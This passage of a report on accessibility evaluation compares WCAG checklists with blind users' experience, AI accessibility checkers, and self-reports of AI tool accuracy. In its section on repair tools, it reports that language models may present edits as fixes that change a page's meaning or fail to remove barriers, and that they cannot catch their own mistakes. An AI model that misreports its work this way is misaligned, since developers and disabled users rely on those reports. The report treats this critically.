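| "IMG_2043" | Pass | Fail | Nothing useful |
| "Can of beans" | Pass | Could go either way | Not which beans |
| "Great Value light red kidney beans, can" | Pass | Pass | The product, but not the allergens on the label |

The simple rule only checks that the photo has some alt text. The auditor has to decide what the photo is for, and will probably conclude that it shows which product is on sale. If the allergens appear only in a second photo of the back of the can, that photo needs its own alt text, and an auditor could reasonably fail a page where that text is "back of can". But if the shop shows only the front, the page can pass without giving a shopper with an allergy the information she needs.

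The criterion also lets developers mark purely decorative images so that screen readers skip them. If a developer wrongly marks the product photo as decorative, the page still satisfies the simple rule, but the blind shopper hears nothing about the photo.

Two interview studies show that the purpose matters. Stangl, Morris and Gurari (2020), in *Person, Shoes, Tree. Is the Person Naked?*, asked 28 blind and low-vision people about images from different sources. Microsoft's *Alt text that informs* reports that what people wanted to know varied across seven sources, including news, shopping and dating sites.

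In *Going Beyond One-Size-Fits-All Image Descriptions*, Stangl, Verma and colleagues (2021) looked at what people were trying to find out as well as where the image appeared. They presented five images to 28 blind and low-vision people and asked what a description should include in each of five situations, such as buying a gift or planning a trip, which produced 700 answers. For the same image, people wanted details of clothes and furniture when shopping, the landscape and location when planning a trip, and the intentions of the person who posted it when reading social media.

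Some information was useful in every situation, such as who is in the picture, what kind of place it is and what is happening. Stangl and colleagues call this a "minimum viable" description. Hair colour, height and posture mattered in only one situation each. A single description could include everything anyone wanted, but every listener would have to sit through all of it.

The participants described what they would want in imagined situations, which may differ from what they would use in a real shop. The criterion also allows different texts on different sites, because it refers to the image's purpose. But a page normally has one text per image, while its readers have different purposes, so a single pass mark can't show which readers the text served. AI apps that answer follow-up questions reduce the problem, though the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues showed how often such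 answers can be wrong.

### Do blind users meet fewer barriers on sites that conform?

In *Guidelines are Only Half of the Story* (2012), Power, Freire and colleagues compared WCAG with users' experience. They recruited 32 blind people and had ten of them test each of 16 websites. The participants tried tasks such as booking concert tickets, said aloud what they were thinking, and rated how serious each problem was. For each of the 1,383 problems they met, the researchers checked whether a criterion in WCAG 2.0, then the current version, clearly addressed it and whether the page met that criterion.

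| Type of problem | Share |
|---|---|
| No criterion clearly addressed it | 49.6% |
| A criterion addressed it, but the page did not meet the criterion | 42.0% |
| A criterion addressed it and the page met the criterion | 8.4% |

In the two largest groups of problems that the checklist didn't cover, information was missing where people expected it (88 problems) or appeared where they didn't expect it (99). For example, people looking for driving tips found them under a link called "Learn to Drive".

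The last row shows pages that met a criterion but still caused problems for users. Unclear links caused 117 problems, 41 of them on pages that correctly followed the criterion on links. Another 31 problems involved videos without audio description. In 16 of these cases, the page met the level A criterion by offering a text version, but the users wanted to hear a description while the video played.

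Power and colleagues found no significant difference in the number of problems users had between sites that conformed to WCAG 2.0 and sites that didn't. Users had 51 problems on a law office's site that met level AAA, and rated six of them catastrophic. On the site of the sandwich chain Pret, which broke 21 criteria, they had 54 problems and rated three of them catastrophic.

This is weaker evidence against conformance than it seems. The published totals give an average of 59 problems per site for the seven sites the researchers treated as conforming and 108 for the other nine. With only 16 sites, a statistical test can easily miss a real difference. The tasks also varied between sites, so the conforming sites may have been easier to use. Only one site met level AA and one met AAA, because the researchers could find few others.

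Sites that broke more of the different criteria tended to have more problems per user. The correlation was 0.54, which accounts for about 29% of the variation between sites (0.54² ≈ 0.29). The total number of times a site broke the criteria had no significant correlation with problems per user. This matters for automatic reports, which often give the total number of errors. A menu with 40 unlabelled links might produce 40 errors but only one problem for a user, who gives up after the first few links.

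Power and colleagues respond to the objection that an accessibility checklist doesn't need to cover broken links and badly organised sites because they annoy everyone. They argue that blind people rate shared problems as more severe than sighted people do, and that WCAG already covers some general matters, such as error messages. A blind customer who can't buy a ticket has the same difficulty whether or not it is classed as an accessibility problem, but the distinction matters to a regulator who has to show that a site treats disabled people worse. The Power study had no sighted participants, so it can't show which of the problems WCAG misses are specific to blind people.

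Garaventa (2012), replying to the study on a mailing list for accessibility specialists, pointed out that users' familiarity with assistive technology also matters. Of the 32 participants, 14 rated their own screen reader skills as intermediate or basic, and some used screen reader versions several releases old. Some of the problems may therefore have come from the participants' skills or software rather than the websites, although real customers also use old software.

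Other studies found that a similar or smaller share of problems matched the guidelines. Power and colleagues cite a 2004 investigation by Britain's Disability Rights Commission, in which people with various disabilities tried 913 tasks on 100 sites. WCAG 1.0 covered 55% of the problems they reported. In a study with seven users and two sites, the guidelines covered only 27%. Freire's thesis, *Disabled people and the Web* (2012), extended the research beyond blind people by comparing WCAG audits with 3,012 problems met by 32 blind, 19 partially sighted and 13 dyslexic people.

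These figures are all old, and the web has changed a great deal since. Newer work compares checks with users' experience in other ways. *Beyond Checklist Compliance* (2026) compares automatic results for sites in Bangladesh with users' own reports, and cites studies in Argentina and Poland in which users identified barriers that technical measures did not fully describe. But papers from 2026 still cite the 2012 study for the share of problems that WCAG covers, which suggests that a comparable recent count is hard to find.

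The best evidence that conformance helps comes from a 2017 experiment. Sven Schmutz and colleagues randomly assigned 55 people with visual impairments and 55 people without impairments to one of three versions of the same website, which differed in how closely they followed WCAG 2.0. Both groups performed better and gave better ratings when the site followed the guidelines more closely. The content was the same in every version, so simpler tasks can't explain the result. Following the checklist can therefore help people, even though it leaves many of their problems unsolved.

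### What automatic checkers find

A rule-based checker applies fixed rules to a web page, such as requiring a text alternative for every image. *Flow-A11y* cites estimates that such tools reliably detect about 30% to 57% of real WCAG failures. Their coverage looks much lower when counted by criterion. Zhong and colleagues cite a finding that WAVE, a popular checker, covers only 13 of the 86 WCAG criteria.

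Accessibility failures on web pages cluster around a few criteria. WebAIM scans a million home pages every year, and *From Blind Edits to Verified Repair* (2026) reports that six types of error, including poor contrast, missing text alternatives and unlabelled form fields, account for 96% of the failures it detects. The scan is automatic, so this figure leaves out failures that a checker can't detect.

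By a rough estimate, a checker would find 13% to 24% of a blind user's problems. In the study by Power and colleagues, 42.0% of the problems involved a criterion that the page had not met, and the estimate holds if a checker finds 30% to 57% of those. This assumes that checkers are as good at finding the failures that trouble blind users as they are at finding other failures, which nobody has shown.

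*A11yLTLNav* (2026) gives an example of what rules can miss. A dialog window can have a correct label but not receive keyboard focus when it opens, so a blind user may be unable to reach it. A checker that only reads the code will find the label and report no problem.

### How AI checkers get their scores

AI models can judge things that fixed rules can't, such as whether a text alternative fits its image. GenA11y, presented in *Enhancing Web Accessibility* (2025), collects the parts of a page that are relevant to each criterion and asks a language model whether they violate it. Its precision, the share of reported errors that are real, was 94.5%. Its recall, the share of real errors that it reports, was 87.6% (516 of 589 known violations), compared with 38.2% (225) for the next best tool, from IBM.

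Zhong and colleagues later tested GenA11y with four newer models on ten criteria that often require a tester to interact with the page. They also tested their own agent, InterA11y:

| Test | Checker | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GenA11y's own evaluation | GenA11y | 87.6% |
| GenA11y's own evaluation | IBM's checker | 38.2% |
| 682 small test cases for ten criteria | GenA11y | 31.0% |
| 682 small test cases for ten criteria | InterA11y | 76.4% |
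| 197 elements of real pages | Best earlier AI checker | 44.4% |
| 197 elements of real pages | InterA11y | 79.0% |

GenA11y's recall fell from 87.6% to 31.0% mainly because the test changed. GenA11y had no instructions for keyboard use and focus, which made up a large part of the new test. InterA11y also had an advantage on the 682 cases because its developers had used those cases to build it, so the real pages are a fairer comparison.

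The people who built each test decided what counted as a violation of WCAG, so all these scores measure agreement with their reading of the checklist. InterA11y found almost all the errors in text alternatives and link purpose, but only about half of those in keyboard and focus or in feedback such as error messages. Even a tool that found every link violation would have missed the 41 problems that blind people had with links that met the criterion.

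The reference can be another automated tool, which is even further from users. *LLM Based Web Accessibility Repair* (2026) compares an AI checker with axe-core, a rule-based checker. For syntax errors in the code, the AI reported 94% of what axe-core reported, but only 47% of the AI's reports matched axe-core's. The paper suggests that the AI reports too many errors. That may be right, but reporting a real barrier that axe-core missed would also lower the AI's score.

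Professional audits are a better reference, but still incomplete. *Agentic Web Accessibility Auditing* (2026) uses audit reports on scholarly services and explains that the auditors had limited time and found only some of the barriers. An error that the AI finds and the report omits may therefore be real, but accepting such findings as correct would make the test less independent of the AI.

A more direct test would be to fix the errors a checker reports and see whether more disabled people can then finish their tasks. *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* describes a study that came close to this, in which a tool used GPT-4o to restructure shopping sites and the 21 blind and low-vision participants completed tasks faster on the restructured pages.

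### Which needs drop out

W3C has separate advice, known as COGA, for people with cognitive and learning disabilities. It recommends, for example, making each step clear, leaving white space and letting people undo their actions. *From Blind Edits to Verified Repair* notes that this advice goes beyond testable criteria. A tester can measure contrast with a formula, but whether a step is clear depends on who is reading it.

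A need can be left out at several stages. If nobody can state it as a testable requirement, it doesn't become a criterion. If it does become one, it may be placed at level AAA, which laws rarely require. The criteria on reading level and on sign language for recorded video are both at AAA. The reading criterion also sets its threshold at lower secondary education, well above the reading level of many people with intellectual disabilities. Finally, tool developers may leave out the criteria that are hard to automate.

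*SoK* (2024), a survey of accessibility problems, counted 55 types, only 24 of which have explicit guidance in WCAG 2.1. Of the 55 types, 35 affect people with visual impairments, 13 those with motor impairments, six those with cognitive impairments and two those with hearing impairments. The survey counted types of problem in the literature, not how many people have them or how often. There may be few cognitive types because researchers have studied them less, not because people encounter fewer of them.

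AI research has the same gap. *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* lists only one of its 33 studies as using COGA, while nearly all use some version of WCAG. This is a missed opportunity because language models, unlike fixed rules, can simplify a text or explain a step.

WCAG 2.2 partly closes the gap. It limits login steps that depend on memory or puzzles, limits requests for information people have already entered, and requires help to appear in a consistent place. *How does WCAG 2.2 support disabled users?*, from the British charity AbilityNet, describes how the new criteria help particular disabled people. These needs became testable once someone turned them into specific requirements for sites.

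### The case for a checklist

Laws need requirements that a company can know in advance and a court can check. A law that required blind people to be satisfied with a website would leave companies guessing whose satisfaction counted. WCAG 2.2 is an international standard, ISO/IEC 40500, according to W3C's *Introduction to Web Accessibility*, and many laws require web accessibility. In 2024, for example, the US Justice Department chose WCAG 2.1 at level AA for the websites of state and local governments. The consultant Kroes (2026) writes in *Accessibility and AI* that compliance needs definite answers, while a language model may give different answers to the same question.

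Testers also agree more often about criteria than about whether an answer is harmful. In the study by Zhong and colleagues, an accessibility expert and a researcher disagreed on 14 of 211 elements, while the annotators in *DisaBench* disagreed on 143 of 525 answers. But agreement on criteria isn't always so high. Power and colleagues cite a 2010 study in which evaluators failed to reach 80% agreement on half of the WCAG 2.0 criteria, and experts missed 32% of the true problems.

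Checks are cheap enough to repeat on every version of a site. InterA11y costs about one US cent per element with the cheapest model. Checks also allow comparisons between sites and years. *Accessibility in the age of AI* (Gorla, 2026) reports that WebAIM's 2026 scan of a million pages found notably more errors than the year before, after several years of gradual improvement. Gorla suspects that AI-written code contributed. The scan can't prove that, but no panel of users could have detected a trend across so many pages.

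The most important argument for a checklist is that its criteria apply even if nobody on a test panel needs them, so it protects people whom a user test would probably miss. If one disabled person in a hundred has a certain need, a random panel of ten disabled people has less than a 10% chance of including anyone with it. The panel might also prefer a design that doesn't work for someone who is deafblind and reads the screen in braille. Some requirements shouldn't depend on user tests at all. WCAG limits flashing content because it can cause seizures, and nobody should test whether a page is safe by showing it to people with epilepsy.

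The checklist would also help more if sites followed it. In the 2012 study, 42.0% of blind users' problems involved criteria that sites had not met. Some of these problems might have remained even if the sites had met the criteria, as problems did with links that met them, but meeting the existing criteria was an obvious place to start.

W3C does not treat conformance to WCAG as sufficient. Its *Involving Users in Evaluating Web Accessibility* warns that treating accessibility as a checklist risks missing its purpose, the experience of users. It also says that user tests alone can't determine whether a site is accessible, because one disabled person may know little about how others use the web. If someone can't operate a page from the keyboard, the cause might be the page, the browser, the assistive technology or a feature the person doesn't know about. W3C recommends fixing obvious barriers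 first, then testing with a range of users and checking the site against WCAG.

### A longer list, a profile or a required process

W3C is working on a successor, WCAG 3. The 2025 working drafts replace the success criteria with a larger set of requirements, divided into a basic set and others that go further. The drafts cover more cognitive needs, such as clear language, and apply to apps as well as web pages. They also allow "assertions", in which an organisation states that it followed a certain process, such as testing with disabled people. W3C had not yet decided how to calculate conformance and expected the work to take several more years.

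A longer list would help with needs that someone can describe in advance. Of the problems that WCAG 2.0 left uncovered in the 2012 study, slow pages, broken links and documents without an alternative format would be fairly easy to add, but they made up only 54 of the 1,383 problems, or about 4%. The 187 problems with information in unexpected places are much harder to turn into a rule, because a tester has to know what users expect. The earlier rewrite of the list, from WCAG 1.0 to WCAG 2.0, raised coverage of the same problems from 43.3% to 50.4%, which was not a significant improvement.

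A profile for each user group would be more informative than a single pass. It would show, for example, that a site works without vision but that nobody has checked it for people with limited cognition. The European standard EN 301 549 already describes needs in a similar way. But people within a group differ widely, as the screen reader users recorded by Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues did. Many people also belong to several groups, and Stangl and colleagues found that the same person wants different information for different purposes.

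A process requirement, such as a duty to test with disabled people, can reveal needs that nobody thought to put on a list. Canada's standard for accessible AI, for example, asks organisations to involve disabled people. But a company can test with one person, ignore the results and truthfully report that it ran a test. A regulator could reduce this risk by requiring the company to publish who took part, which tasks they failed and what it changed, while keeping the checklist criteria as a minimum that no test result can override.

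## How far can a test rely on what users and tools say they can do?

Tests rely on participants to describe what they can see, hear or do, and on companies to describe what their products can do. These descriptions can be wrong for different reasons. A blind woman knows better than anyone else whether she can read the label on a can, but she may be wrong about how often her app misreads labels because she can't see the mistakes. The app's maker can see them, but has a commercial incentive to understate them.

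### Diagnosis, self-identification and questions about function

Testers first have to decide who counts as a disabled participant. They can ask for a diagnosis, ask people whether they consider themselves disabled, or ask what they have difficulty doing.

The best-known questions about difficulty come from the Washington Group on Disability Statistics, which the United Nations Statistical Commission set up in 2001. Its short set asks about seeing, hearing, walking or climbing steps, remembering or concentrating, washing or dressing, and communicating. The possible answers are no difficulty, some difficulty, a lot of difficulty, and "cannot do at all". A person normally counts as disabled if they give either of the last two answers to at least one question. The questions avoid the word "disability" because some people who wouldn't call themselves disabled will say that they can't climb stairs.

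The methods would sort these five invented people differently:

| Person | Diagnosis | Self-identification | Washington Group short set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaf signer who sees Deaf people as a language community | In | Out | In |
| Man of 80 who can't read labels, blames his age and has never seen an eye doctor | Out | Out | In |
| Woman with severe anxiety who calls herself disabled | In | In | Probably out |
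| Dyslexic woman who never had an assessment but calls herself disabled | Out | In | Probably out |
| Man with early multiple sclerosis and few symptoms | In | Could go either way | Out |

In 2022, Jean Hall and colleagues applied the Washington Group's short set of questions to a US survey of people who had reported a disability, and the questions missed 43% of them. The short set doesn't ask about anxiety or depression, for example, although a longer version does. The Washington Group wrote the questions for censuses, so that countries could compare their figures. A team that used the short set to recruit testers for a mental health chatbot would miss many of the chatbot's users.

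Garg and colleagues combined two criteria, requiring people to identify as blind or low-vision and to use a screen reader. This left out people with low vision who enlarge the text instead. Silverman and colleagues, in the American Foundation for the Blind's survey, counted anyone who reported a disability or a health condition. About half of their disabled respondents (524) had a chronic health condition, and some of these may not consider themselves disabled.

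For a product test, the most useful question is usually about the task. *The development and evaluation of the SmartAbility Android Application* (Whittington, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) describes an app that recommends assistive technology to people with reduced physical ability. In the group's earlier trials of head tracking, suitability depended on a person's range of movement, not their condition. Testers of the can app could likewise ask people how they currently find out what is in a can. A diagnosis can still add useful information, since people with macular disease often read worse than their eye-chart results suggest.

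### The seven principles of ability-based design

Asking about function rather than diagnosis fits ability-based design, in which the system adapts to what a person can do. Jacob Wobbrock and colleagues set out seven principles for it in 2011. The examples in the last column apply these principles to the can app.

| Principle | Meaning | What a tester could check |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Designers build on what people can do | Whether the app makes use of touch and hearing |
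| Accountability | If people perform poorly, designers change the system, not the people | Whether the team responded to bad photos with a better camera screen or a training leaflet |
| Adaptation | The interface adapts itself, or users can adapt it | Whether someone with a tremor can get a longer delay before the photo |
| Transparency | Users can see, preview and undo adaptations | Whether the app announces that it has changed a setting |
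| Performance | The system can measure or predict how well someone does | Whether the app registers that she needs four photos every time |
| Context | The system can sense the situation and its effect on ability | Whether the app copes with a dark kitchen |
| Commodity | The system uses cheap, widely available hardware and software | Whether it runs on her current phone |

Wobbrock and colleagues require only the first two and recommend the others. In a 2018 revision, they replaced "commodity" with "availability". Researchers have since proposed ability heuristics, which are rules of thumb for inspecting a product with people's abilities in mind. An inspector can use them before the team has recruited anyone, but still has to guess what users can do.

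### Asking people what they can do, or measuring it

The principles allow both asking users about their abilities and measuring those abilities. In *AdaptType*, Kong, Pavani and colleagues (2026) distinguish systems that sense a user's abilities and adjust themselves from systems that users configure, and note that most research has focused on sensing.

Whittington and colleagues tried both self-reports and sensor measurements. The first version of their app had people tick "Easy", "Difficult" or "Impossible" for each movement, but ticking small boxes takes finger control that some users don't have. The second version used the phone's sensors. It counted steps for 40 seconds, used the camera to detect smiling and blinking, and had people move their wrists while holding the phone and blow into the microphone. It kept the tick boxes for abilities that the phone couldn't detect.

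Eighteen students aged 15 to 19 at a special school tried the second version and gave it a usability score of 72.5 out of 100, which counts as good. The score measures how pleasant the app was to use, not whether its sensors were right about what the students could do. In the speech test, for example, people repeated a phrase and the app judged their speech by whether the phone could transcribe it. A student whom friends and teachers understand well could fail, because general speech recognisers have done badly with disordered speech.

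A person's answer can also be true and still mislead the designer. Kong and colleagues worked with three women who have upper-body impairments to develop a system for typing in virtual reality. Waving a hand to select a letter looked suitable because it needed no fine finger control, and the women would have said they could do it, but they became tired within a few trials. One of them would also have said she could pinch her fingers together, but the headset only detected the pinch if she first opened them wide.

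Leaving every choice to the user didn't work either. Each of the three spent more than an hour going through the options and could no longer remember which settings had suited them. The final version therefore starts from the person's description of their abilities, recommends a setup, and lets them try and change it. In a test with ten other people, dictation alone had a failure rate of 15.1%, which fell to 2.0% when they could use other input methods to correct mistakes. A tester could likewise ask first, then watch the person do the task for long enough to see whether they get tired.

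### When a chatbot ignores what users have told it

Disabled people also describe their abilities to AI tools, and the tools don't always act on that information. For *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States who use, or used to use, assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. When asked whether they had told an assistant about their disability, six first described an instruction rather than a diagnosis. One blind participant mentions using a screen reader and asks the assistant to leave out unnecessary asterisks. Another participant told ChatGPT about their wheelchair to get ideas for accessible outings, but never named their condition.

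Some participants did name a diagnosis, expecting the model to know what it implied. One who has spinal muscular atrophy, which weakens the muscles, asked about a medicine and got a warning not to stand up too quickly, though they can't stand. A power wheelchair user had discussed their muscular dystrophy with an assistant while planning a diet. When they later mentioned feeling unwell, it replied, "Why don't you get up and take a walk?" In total, five of the 12 participants said an assistant had ignored a physical limit they had stated, usually by assuming a nondisabled body.

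Assistants also overused details about users. After the same wheelchair user once mentioned that caregivers prepare things in the morning, the assistant added a reminder to have the caregivers loosen the bottle cap whenever it suggested a glass of water, even when no caregivers were there.

These are recollections from a small group, many of whom were experienced with technology, so they can't show how often assistants make such mistakes. But they suggest an easy test, in which a tester tells the assistant "I can't stand", changes the subject, then asks for advice and counts the answers that require standing. Questions where the limit makes no difference would show whether the assistant keeps bringing it up. The user's own statement is the right standard here, because testers don't need to verify it to see that the advice contradicts it. The test should also include people who state a need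 without naming a condition. The questions in *AccessEval* don't cover this well because they mention a type of disability.

### Mistakes that users don't notice

Self-report is much weaker evidence of whether an AI tool is accurate. *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (Hong and Kacorri, 2024) tested how well 12 blind and low-vision people could tell when an object recogniser was wrong. At home, each person photographed 15 packaged products, some of which feel alike, such as Coke and Diet Coke. If the app responded "Don't know", they took another photo. Once it named a product, they said whether they thought the name was right. Everyone went through all the products twice.

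The app was right 76% of the time, and participants noticed an average of 49% of its errors. In the second round they decided faster but did no better. The app also seemed more accurate than it was. The published averages add up to 29.5 answers per person, of which participants believed 25.5 (86%), but only 22.7 (77%) were correct.

This has an awkward consequence for satisfaction surveys. If a is the share of answers that are correct and d is the share of errors that the user notices, and the user never doubts a correct answer, then:

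accuracy as it seems to the user = a + (1 − a) × (1 − d)

Suppose one app is right 90% of the time and its mistakes are so strange that users notice all of them. It would seem 90% accurate to them. A second app is right only 80% of the time, but its mistakes are plausible and users notice one in ten, so it would seem 98% accurate (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.90). Users would rate the less accurate app higher, even if they described their experience honestly.

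The 49% comes from a small group whose members varied widely, and from an older recogniser that covered only 15 products. Participants were also looking for errors, so people may notice fewer at home. But at home they know what they bought, and would be suspicious if an app reported turmeric when they had none.

Outside the test, many people don't check an app's results. Hong and Kacorri asked participants about each camera app they used regularly, and in nine of the 20 combinations of person and app, the person never verified the results. Some trusted the app, and others thought errors were easy to spot. In Garg and colleagues' survey, more than half of respondents checked product captions with a sighted person "rarely" or less often. Some errors come to light only through their effects. One respondent realised something was wrong when a medicine lasted far too long, and confirmed it with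 the pharmacy.

People check more when a mistake could be serious. The blind participants in *Say It My Way* (2026) preferred to have a sighted person or several AI tools confirm things like medicine labels and medical reports. To check a colour, one participant would ask the same AI a couple of times. Repeating the question catches errors that vary from one answer to the next, but if a model always describes a navy shirt as black, asking again makes the wrong answer more convincing.

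Users may also blame themselves for a model's errors. *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) reports that participants often blamed low-stakes errors on their own camera work or lighting, and usually had no way to tell whether the photo or the model was at fault. A user who blames the photo has no reason to complain about the model, so the developer may never hear of the error.

Users can judge some technical matters well, though. Garg and colleagues asked respondents how much six photo problems affected captions, and respondents rated framing and blur the most harmful and rotation the least. In the researchers' later test, rotation also did less damage than blur or bad framing. People probably learn this by seeing how the caption changes when they retake a photo.

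### What the 2026 American Foundation for the Blind survey can show

The largest set of self-reports on these tools comes from a survey by Silverman and colleagues, published in March 2026. Between July and October 2025, 1,735 US adults who used AI at least occasionally completed it, 665 of them nondisabled. More than 15 disability organisations helped develop the survey, which used plain language and let people answer online, by phone or in American Sign Language. These options reduce the risk of excluding people, but 72% of the sample had at least a bachelor's degree, and people who had given up on AI were not eligible.

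The survey asked whether an AI tool had ever made a mistake that hurt people or made their lives harder. Disabled and nondisabled people used voice assistants at similar rates, and roughly 13% of users in each group described such a mistake (121 disabled and 76 nondisabled users). But in a supplement published in August 2026, Hanuschock and Silverman report that caption errors had harmed 13 of 54 deaf and hard-of-hearing users (24%), compared with 14 of 315 nondisabled users (4%). The gap for image descriptions was smaller but still large.

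One possible reason is that anyone notices when a voice assistant calls an ex-partner by mistake, while a hearing person can often ignore a wrong caption because they heard the speaker. A deaf person may act on the error. One caption user got the wrong date for their citizenship ceremony.

These percentages can't replace error rates, because they also depend on how often people use the tools. The true figures are higher, because people can't report mistakes they never found out about. People's answers about whether they use a tool are also uncertain. Of the 705 people who first answered "yes" or "not sure" when asked whether they had used AI to describe images or read text aloud, 73 later indicated that they didn't use it. The August analysis excludes them, which may be why some of its percentages differ slightly from those in March.

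The survey offers individual accounts of checking AI output. One person avoided serious mistakes on a tax form because a human checked what the AI had read out. Another asked for the directions on a tube of skin medication, and the AI answered that they should chew four tablets twice a day. The error was obvious because the tube contained cream. If the AI had answered that the cream should be applied four times a day instead of twice, the person would probably have believed it.

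### Conformance reports and the accessiBe case

Buyers of software often ask for an Accessibility Conformance Report, in which the vendor describes how well its product meets WCAG or another standard. Vendors usually write it on the Voluntary Product Accessibility Template, a form from the Information Technology Industry Council, a US trade association. For each criterion, they enter "Supports", "Partially Supports", "Does Not Support" or "Not Applicable", and can add remarks. Vendors don't have to hire an outside auditor, and no official body certifies the result.

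The form defines "Supports" as meeting the criterion without known defects. A vendor that has hardly tested its product knows of few defects, so it can honestly enter "Supports" more often than a vendor that tested thoroughly. A report with several "Partially Supports" entries and detailed remarks may therefore be better evidence than one that lists only "Supports". The buyer should also look for the product version, the date, and the screen readers and methods the testers used. In 2015, the librarian Laura DeLancey checked vendors' reports on library databases against automatic tests and found some claims inaccurate.

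Advertising can claim much more for a tool than these reports do. accessiBe sold accessWidget, code that site owners add to a website and that uses AI to change its pages for visitors. It claimed the product could make any website conform to WCAG and keep it that way. In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, announced that accessiBe would pay $1 million to settle a complaint that these claims were false. According to the FTC, the product failed to fix basic parts of some sites, such as menus, headings, tables and images. The FTC also alleged that accessiBe had presented reviews as independent without disclosing its ties to the reviewers.

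The final order, from April 2025, bars the company from claiming without evidence that its automated products can make any website conform to WCAG. The case ended in a settlement, so no court ruled on the allegations. But the claim would have been hard to support. Automatic checkers miss many WCAG failures, so an automatic product couldn't confirm that a whole site conformed. To support the claim, the company would have needed people to audit a varied sample of its customers' sites.

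### Models that check their own repairs

Developers now also use AI models to repair pages, and a model may report a barrier as fixed when it isn't. *From Blind Edits to Verified Repair* cites earlier work in which models changed the meaning of parts of a page through edits presented as fixes.

*LLM Based Web Accessibility Repair* used the rule-based checker axe-core to evaluate repairs by Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model. More than 99.7% of the repairs were valid code, and 80.2% of cases improved, but fewer than 26% had no detected errors afterward. About 30% of the repairs changed the structure of the page. A vendor could truthfully advertise the tool with any of the first three figures. Having the model review and refine its own repairs in several rounds took 52% more computing but did not improve the results, perhaps because the model was no better at finding its mistakes than at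 avoiding them.

*From Blind Edits to Verified Repair* had six small open models rewrite the styling of 20 live websites, for example to improve contrast or line spacing. Ten of the sites had many errors and ten were already very accessible. One model never produced usable code. The other five made 100 attempts, of which 24 improved a site and 20 made one worse. If anything, damage was more frequent on the sites that were already accessible. The models worked from the style code without seeing the finished page.

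The researchers then built a separate checker that tests the page before and after each change and accepts the change only if the number of errors falls. It found all 57 planted errors and rejected all 126 deliberately harmful changes. This is much safer than relying on the model's own report, but it guards only against errors the checker can detect. If developers used the same method for text alternatives, with a rule that checks only whether one is present, it would accept "IMG_2043" as a repair for a missing description.

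A stronger model would make fewer mistakes, but being good at using a website doesn't make a model good at judging its accessibility. Zhong and colleagues cite a study by Santana and colleagues which found that the two abilities are distinct and that general web agents were still unreliable at judging accessibility.

### Which claims need a measurement

Testers can learn users' preferences by asking about them, but not by testing a tool's accuracy. Hanuschock and Silverman found that 60% of image description users would rather have an AI than a person read a sensitive document, provided the tool did not save or share the image. If a technology company received the image, only 17% of disabled users still preferred the AI. The situations were hypothetical, though, and people may choose differently when they urgently need to read a letter.

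Users know their needs best, but they can't easily ask for a feature they don't know is possible. Taheri and colleagues interviewed 12 people, one of whom learned only during the interview that assistants can remember earlier conversations.

Only the user can say whether a task was tiring or humiliating, but people who have adapted for years may not think to mention the extra work. One participant in the same study was so used to finding workarounds that they felt "a kind of an apathy" about how designers build the app. Testers should record how many photos and minutes a task takes, as well as asking how hard it felt.

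To measure a tool's accuracy, testers need to compare its output with a source other than the user's impression, such as the printed label, the pharmacy's record or a correct transcript. Safety also depends on how serious each mistake is and whether the user would notice it in time. Testers can measure whether users notice by including some known wrong answers, without using real medicines, and telling participants about them afterwards.

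Many claims raise several questions at once. A maker that advertises an app as helping blind people read medicine labels implies that blind people want to use it for this, that they can operate it, that it reads the dose correctly, and that they will notice when it doesn't. Blind users can tell testers whether they want the app, and testers can watch them try it to see whether they can operate it. To check the dose, someone has to compare the app's answers with the labels. To check whether users notice errors, testers have to plant wrong answers and see whether users catch them. A maker is most believable when it reports a defect in its own app, since it has little reason to invent one.

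## Why should disabled people take part in evaluation, and what speaks against it?

Disabled people know best whether they want a tool and how tiring it is to use, but they often can't tell how accurate it is. A developer could therefore survey users, take some measurements, and involve disabled people no further. The arguments for involving them further concern what they know, who should share in decisions that affect them, and whether their participation leads to better tools. A self-driving car is a better test of these arguments than the can app, because it can injure someone who never chose to use it.

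### The wheelchair user who moves backwards

In *Start your machine learning engines and race to the edge!* (2017), Jutta Treviranus describes her friend Adam, who has cerebral palsy and propels his wheelchair backwards with his feet. He is faster than most pedestrians, looks over his shoulder and doesn't keep to a straight line. At intersections, well-meaning strangers may grab the chair, turn it round and push him back onto the sidewalk. His condition also affects his speech, which makes it hard to explain that he knew what he was doing. Treviranus predicted that machines were unlikely to understand him any better than strangers do, but the article doesn't report a test of this.

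In *We Count*, a talk at a W3C workshop during the COVID-19 pandemic, Treviranus described testing models that guide automated vehicles at intersections. In 2015, she tried them on the case of a friend who propels her wheelchair backwards. Every model would have driven on and run her friend over. The developers told her to come back when the models had been trained on more data about people in wheelchairs at intersections. When she did, the models made the same choice "with greater confidence".

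She told the story again in August 2026 on a podcast, This is HCD's *The Human Starburst* (2026). This time she gave the date as 2013 and said that a transport ministry had asked for the test. She also said that others sometimes retell it inaccurately. The US disability rights group DREDF, for example, describes a single model that failed to recognise the friend as a person, which isn't in either of her accounts.

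Her accounts give different dates, and she describes the friend as a man in 2017 and as a woman later, so she may have had two people in mind. Neither account of the test names the models or gives their confidence scores. DREDF fairly calls the story anecdotal evidence, and the story can't show how today's cars behave.

The result is plausible, though. Suppose a model estimates the chance that a wheelchair will move the way it faces from the n wheelchairs it has seen, f of which did so:

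estimated chance = (f + 1) / (n + 2)

After ten wheelchairs that all moved forwards, the estimate is 11/12, or 92%. After 1,000 wheelchairs, one of which moved backwards, it rises to 1,000/1,002, or 99.8%. Real driving systems are far more complicated, but they also learn what is usual from examples. More data can therefore make a model more confident without making it safer for the friend.

An average score could hide a failure that affects few people. If one crossing in 100,000 involved someone who moves backwards, a self-driving car that failed at all of those crossings would still succeed at 99.999% of crossings overall. Treviranus (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) vs. Difference*, argues that AI favours the average even when the training data represent disabled people in full proportion, and that risk assessments will dismiss the harm to them as anecdotal. The argument is too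 strong if it means that no system can handle a rare case, since developers can make a car stop whenever it detects an unfamiliar movement. But they have to know that such cases exist and test for them.

### The argument from knowledge

The argument that disabled people know things other testers miss can be put like this:

1. People who live with a barrier learn things about tasks, workarounds and costs that others tend to miss.
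2. A test that ignores this knowledge can pass a tool that fails these people.
3. The most reliable way to get the knowledge into a test is to have disabled people take part.
4. So disabled people should take part in evaluation.

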